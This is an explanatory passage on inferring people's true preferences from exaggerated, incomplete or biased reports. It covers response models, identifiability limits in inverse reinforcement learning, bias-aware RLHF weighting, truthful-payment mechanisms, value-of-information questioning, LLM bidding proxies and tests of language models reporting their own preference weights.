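High reports need correcting even when nobody exaggerates. In the calibrated model of students' mistakes, each reported course value contains a random error with a standard deviation of 23 points. If true values are normally distributed with an average of 50 and the same standard deviation, the best estimate of the true value after a report of 90 is 70. A program that made this adjustment would be less likely to buy a course just because the student typed too high a number.

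### Response models for omission, neglect and overstatement

A program that treats a blank as zero already uses a response model, but a poor one, since it is accurate only if people leave out just the worthless options. A better model treats a blank as "below the lowest value reported", as the neural networks in the course simulations did. If a member values two machines at 10 and 8 and leaves three blank, the value of each blank machine is between 0 and 8. If all values from 0 to 10 were equally likely beforehand, a blank machine is worth 4 on average.

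The member may also have overlooked a machine, in which case the blank carries no information and the average stays at 5. If the agent thinks that a quarter of blanks are oversights, it should expect 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 5 = 4.25. Similarly, an agent that thinks the renter turned down flat A, when the renter never saw it, will learn a dislike that doesn't exist. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman and colleagues in which a wrong assumption about the set of options a person was choosing from sometimes had catastrophic results.

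For ignored attributes, the agent can use a mixture over the sets of attributes S that the person might have considered:

P(report | u) = Σ P(S) × P(report | u, S)

The latent-class models of choice surveys have the same form. Suppose half of all renters care about noise, and 40 percent of those who care forget to mention it. A renter who says nothing about noise then cares about it with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) = 2/7, or about 29 percent. An agent can account for this uncertainty by giving noise a weight between zero and the full weight.

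An agent can model overstatement as an unknown multiplier m for each person, so that report = m × u, where u is the true value. Suppose a member reports 12 for a machine, and the agent considers multipliers of 1, 2 and 3 equally likely. The true value is then 12, 6 or 4. If the prior probabilities of those values were in the proportions 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the agent should expect a true value of 0.2 × 12 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.2.

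All of one person's reports share the same multiplier, so the agent can use evidence about one report to correct the others. Suppose the member once reported 10 for a different machine, then refused a credit worth 4 for it and accepted one worth 6. That puts its true value between 4 and 6. Of the three multipliers, only 2 fits, so the machine reported at 12 is worth 6. A multiplier can't describe a renter who inflates only the favourite flat. For that, the agent has to estimate a separate bonus for the favourite.

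### High value or exaggeration

The agent in the machine example knew how often people exaggerate. An agent that has to learn this from the reports faces an identification problem, meaning that different explanations fit the data equally well.

| Members who value the machine at 9 | Others who say 9 anyway | All who say 9 | Average true value behind a 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0% | 75% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 7 |
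| 0% | 75% | 75% | 3 |

No number of additional reports would help the agent choose between these rows. Asking each member about more machines would not help either, because someone who reports high values for everything may have a large multiplier or a great need for machines.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a much more general version of this for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. The paper models a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner could produce the same behaviour whatever the person wanted. The program is already given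 exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

Three absurd explanations fit any behaviour at all:

- The person wants exactly what they do, and has never made a mistake.
- The person hates everything they do, and always picks the worst action.
- The person wants nothing and acts by reflex.

A preference for simple explanations may not rule out these absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible because they need little more than a description of the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with informal arguments, that a sensible explanation has to add detail, such as why an irrelevant number sways people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. Even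 without this conjecture, simplicity can't be used to distinguish a person from someone with the opposite desires who fails at everything, because reversing both the planner and the reward function makes the description hardly any longer.

An agent therefore needs assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that it can't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. The machine example assumes that everyone who values the machine at 9 says 9. People rely on such assumptions whenever they judge that a friend has made a mistake, and they often agree with each other, so Armstrong and Mindermann don't regard the problem as hopeless.

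### Learning a bias or assuming one

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tested how well an agent can infer what people want under two fairly weak assumptions. Simulated people walked through small mazes towards squares with different rewards. Some types were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the types also acted with random noise. A neural network learned how each type planned and then inferred what that type wanted. The table shows the reward a perfect planner would collect using the inferred values, as a share of the best possible reward, averaged over all types.

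| What the program assumed or learned | Share of best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumed good planning with random noise | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner, starting from a near-perfect one | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row shows the identification problem in practice. Without a constraint keeping the planner close to sensible behaviour, the program learned almost nothing about what the walkers wanted.

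Learning beat both fixed assumptions, but the neural network planned imprecisely. When the walker had no bias, an exact planning formula scored 98.1 percent, while the network that had learned from known rewards scored 86.9 percent. The exact formula, which assumed no bias, also scored 96 percent or more for four of the five biased types without noise, but below 9 percent for two of the noisy types. In these mazes, ignoring random error did more harm than getting the bias wrong, perhaps because a program only had to find the best square to do well. Shah and colleagues conclude that designers need a middle ground between learning everything from data and building in known biases.

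Any assumed bias will be somewhat wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong, Bhatia and Dragan show how bad this can be. They prove that for continuous actions, such as steering, a model of the person can be almost exactly right everywhere and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data, which is unlikely to occur naturally. Under a further condition, they prove a reassuring limit:

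average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour

The divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and c is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to what the person wants. Roughly, the condition is that if wanting something more makes an action less likely, wanting it even more can't make that action likely again. A simple navigation problem breaks this condition.

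In the machine example, a small error in the assumed rate of exaggeration changes the agent's estimate only slightly. If half of those who value the machine at 3 exaggerate but the agent assumes 60 percent do, it will respond to a report of 9 by estimating the true value at 6.75 instead of 7. That changes the decision only if a colleague's value lies between 6.75 and 7.

Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed short of the landing pad. The researchers inferred the pad's location more accurately as they moved their assumed model from a near-perfect player towards an imitation of these people. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one game and one pooled imitation of ten players. The theory also assumes that the data point to a single reward function, which sets aside the problem Armstrong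 and Mindermann raised.

A bias can help an agent infer what someone wants, if the agent understands the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, gives an example with a dangerous hole and two rewards. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about which one they prefer. An optimist risks the hole to head for the larger reward, which reveals their preference. According to Skalse and Abate, the same study confirmed that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors and that better models reduce them.

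### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has clarified when an agent can get around the identification problem, though the problem remains. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) simulate users who repeatedly choose among options with unknown success rates. A user with a static bias always misreads results in the same way, for instance by taking half of all failures for successes. If an option succeeds 60 percent of the time, this user sees success 80 percent of the time (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8). An unbiased user whose option succeeds 80 percent of the time will behave identically. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which user is biased, however long they watch.

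Confirmation bias is easier to expose because its strength depends on what the user already believes. If the observer makes a favoured option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives it up, while a user with a strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and sticks with it. In simulations, 16 consecutive forced failures separated the two types almost completely. A gentler version that interfered only when users picked the option themselves took 27 rounds but subjected unbiased users to only 9.6 failures on average. Forced failures can't reveal a static bias in users who miss some of their successes but recognise every failure.

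Biechy and colleagues did not test real people. They warn that even 16 forced failures would frustrate users badly, and say that designers should strictly prohibit fabricated outcomes. Using consenting participants and small stakes would avoid part of the problem. An agent can also usually check whether someone exaggerates by offering them a real choice instead of sabotaging one.

A different approach is to give suspicious answers less influence. The training of language models on human comparisons usually relies on the choice-survey formula, here for two answers and with an extra parameter β:

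P(person prefers answer 1) = logistic(β × (r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers, and the logistic function turns any number into a probability. The parameter β measures how reliably people pick the better answer, and developers normally use one β for every comparison. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have a language model estimate the probability D that a bias affected each comparison, then set:

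β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a comparison with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. Suppose 75 of 100 people give a biased answer and 25 give the right one, and the language model assigns D = 0.8 to the biased answers and D = 0.2 to the right ones. At the start of training, when both answers have the same estimated reward, each comparison affects the estimate in proportion to its β. The 25 right answers then have a total weight of about 24 and the 75 biased ones about 4, so the right answers have more influence even though there are fewer of them.

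Horter and colleagues trained a model on data with this ratio of three biased answers to one correct one, and it chose unbiased answers more often than a model trained without the adjustment. The method evaluates the chosen answer as well as the question, so it keeps good answers to tricky questions. But they created the biased preferences by relabelling problems about probability and similar subjects. A language model can recognise a statistical fallacy, but it has no comparable way to recognise that a renter has overrated flat B. If its assessments of bias are themselves biased, the training will favour the wrong minority of answers.

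*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning, so their errors can change over time. It notes that earlier research on modelling suboptimal people assumed fixed behaviour. For example, a renter's reaction to the tenth flat they view is probably a better guide to what they want than their reaction to the first.

### Data that separate value from bias

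The most direct evidence comes from choices that require members to give something up. Suppose the agent goes to the team where 75 percent say 9 and offers each of those members a choice between the machine and a credit worth 6. Members who value the machine at 9 will choose it, and those who value it at 3 will take the credit. If two-thirds choose the machine, only the middle row of the earlier table fits. The agent could make the offer to a random sample and apply the result to everyone else, as long as knowing about the offer doesn't change how members answer.

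Payments can also discourage exaggeration. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism to people who may answer comparisons strategically. The mechanism charges each person for the loss that their presence causes the others. In the earlier example, Anna valued machines X and Y at 10 and 8, and Ben valued them at 9 and 2. If Anna exaggerates and gets X, Ben's value falls from 9 to 2, so she has to pay 7 for a gain of only 2 and would do better by telling the truth. But richer people have an advantage, as they do when people buy votes with money.

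Data from several tasks can help too. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) reviews studies that used several environments, or several people, to narrow down the possible reward functions. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), data from sufficiently different environments can guarantee that an inferred reward function carries over to a new environment, even if the data don't fully identify the function. These gains depend on assumptions about how people plan. If a person's bias can change freely from task to task, each task adds an unknown bias as well as data. Shah and colleagues assume the same planner in every task but admit that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

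The agent can use reports from many people to learn how much exaggeration varies between them, but only if it can check some of the reports. It can then rely mainly on the group's average to correct a newcomer's reports, and on personal history to correct those of someone it knows well. One of the safety margins for supercomputer run times is set this way. Without any checks, the agent can't tell a large group that exaggerates everything by 50% from one that actually wants 50% more of everything.

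### Choosing what to ask

Every question takes up someone's time, so an agent should ask the ones most likely to improve its decision. Decision theorists measure this as the value of information:

value of a question = expected value of the best choice after the answer − expected value of the best choice now

In the machine example, the agent's best choice after hearing 9 is to give the machine to the colleague who values it at 8. Suppose a check could reveal the member's true value. There is a two-thirds chance that this value is 9, in which case the member would get the machine. Otherwise the colleague would. The expected value would be 9 × 2/3 + 8 × 1/3 = 8.67, so the check is worth 0.67. If one result in ten were wrong, it would be worth 0.43. Asking "are you sure?" is worth nothing if people who exaggerate always say yes.

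A question can also be worthless because the answer wouldn't change what the agent does. If the colleague valued the machine at 10, the agent would have no reason to find out whether the member was exaggerating.

Chajewska, Koller and Parr applied this idea to utility elicitation in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (2000). Their program starts with a probability distribution over people's utility functions, asks the question with the highest value of information, updates the distribution and repeats. It stops when the expected loss from acting on the current distribution is small enough. Guo and Sanner (2010), in *Real-time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries*, replaced questions about gambles with comparisons between two options and allowed for noisy answers. They used approximations because exact calculations would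 have been too slow to run while a person waited.

Asking more questions averages out random mistakes but not systematic ones. If the renter inflates every answer about flat B and the response model doesn't allow for it, the agent will only become more confident in the wrong value.

### Language models as go-betweens

Since about 2025, researchers have also used language models to ask the questions. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) studies auctions in which people bid for bundles of goods. Each bidder has a proxy, a program that talks to the bidder and bids on their behalf. The auctioneer uses the bids to work out an allocation and prices, then asks each proxy whether its bidder is satisfied. If not, the proxy revises its bid and the auctioneer repeats the process.

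The conventional proxy learns one bundle at a time. If a bidder says that an apple, a banana and a strawberry are together worth $6, the proxy removes one item after another and asks whether the value changes. If only the banana can be removed without changing the value, the proxy records $6 for the apple and strawberry. It values any other bundle at the highest value recorded for a bundle within it, or at zero if there is none. The proxy therefore values a strawberry on its own at zero until it asks the bidder about it.

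A language-model proxy can instead estimate a value for every unmentioned bundle, based on a description of the auction and everything the bidder has told it. One version also starts by asking the bidder a question in plain language. The best design reached nearly efficient allocations with up to five times fewer questions than the conventional proxy.

The researchers worried that the proxy would guess too high, which could raise prices and leave a bidder paying more than the goods were worth to them, so they multiplied its guesses by 0.75. A guess of $8 becomes $6. This is a crude response model, and it corrects only the language model's guesses, not the bidder's own statements. Other language models played the bidders, using short written descriptions of their tastes, and the researchers assumed they answered truthfully. If a real bidder overstated a value, the proxy's guesses about similar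 bundles would rise too, and the discount might or might not offset the error.

### Can a language model state its own weights?

An agent that has learned a user's preferences may store them in a neural network, where the user can't read them. The user could catch mistakes more easily if the agent could say how much weight it gives to rent or noise. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, could report such weights. They made up 100 characters who each faced one kind of choice, such as between flats or between refrigerators, and gave each character random weights on five attributes. They trained the models on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights. They then estimated the weights each model was actually using from new choices it made, and asked it to report those weights in separate conversations.

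| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model learned the characters' preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After it learned them | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row compares the original models' reports with the weights that the trained models used, and shows that common sense about what people like in a flat would not have been enough to report those weights accurately. Random weights strengthen the design for the same reason, since a character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The extra training also improved the models' reports about preferences that the researchers had not given them.

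Even 0.75 is below the 0.80 or more that people reached when they described how they had chosen between homes, although the tasks differed. The correlation can also be high even when the weights are too equal. Both models date from 2024, so the figures may be out of date.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such results amount to introspection. They argue that introspection requires a model to draw on internal states that can't be inferred from its input, and to represent those states as its own. They retested two other kinds of experiment. In one, simple classifiers that saw only the input predicted facts about a model's internal activity as well as the model did. In the other, models asked to detect tampering with their internal states often gave false positives when the prompt was merely unusual.

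Singh and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on weights, and they credit it with strong controls against guessing from the input. They object that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge, a possibility that Plunkett and colleagues also acknowledge. A model might have learned the fact "this character dislikes high ceilings" alongside the habit of choosing low ones, and could report that fact without observing its own choices. Stored knowledge is good enough for a user checking an agent's weights while it is accurate, but later training could change the agent's choices without updating its description of them. Comparing reported weights with weights estimated from a few test choices would catch this.

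### Correction and consent

One objection to all these methods is that they override people by letting a program act on something other than what the person said. A renter who says that flat B is worth 0.75 may resent an agent that enters 0.6 on the grounds that renters usually exaggerate. The correction can also be unfair to honest people. In the machine example, two-thirds of the members who say 9 mean it, but because others exaggerate, they lose the machine to a colleague who values it less.

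In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue, as Slovic does, that people construct their preferences. They add that a single utility function may not capture values that people can't easily trade off against each other. If there is no fixed number to recover, a "corrected" value reflects the designer's idea of good reasoning, as do Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a tension between following people's feedback and avoiding its biases, but cite evidence that people sometimes want a machine to follow their intention over their literal words.

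The agent can reduce the conflict by asking for confirmation. The renter who chose flat B, which is on a main road, has said nothing about noise. The agent can point out the road and ask whether noise matters, which leaves the final decision to the renter. It should not switch to flat A by itself, since there is only a 29 percent chance that the renter cares about noise. If the renter does care, flat A is better by 0.04, so the question is worth about 0.01 on a scale where the best possible flat scores 1. The gain is small, but the question takes a few seconds and the renter will live with the choice for years.

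Confirmation works best for omissions, because a person who has forgotten something usually has no reason to deny it. It works less well for sincere overstatement, because a renter who loves flat B will confirm the 0.75. An agent acting only for that renter should arguably accept the figure after mentioning the drawbacks.

When several people share the machines, the agent can't rely on one member's confirmation, because the others bear the loss if it is false. The agent can instead offer the member a choice between the machine and a credit worth 6. A member who really values the machine at 9 can turn down the credit to show that the machine is worth more than 6 to them, and doesn't have to accept an estimate based on how other people behave.
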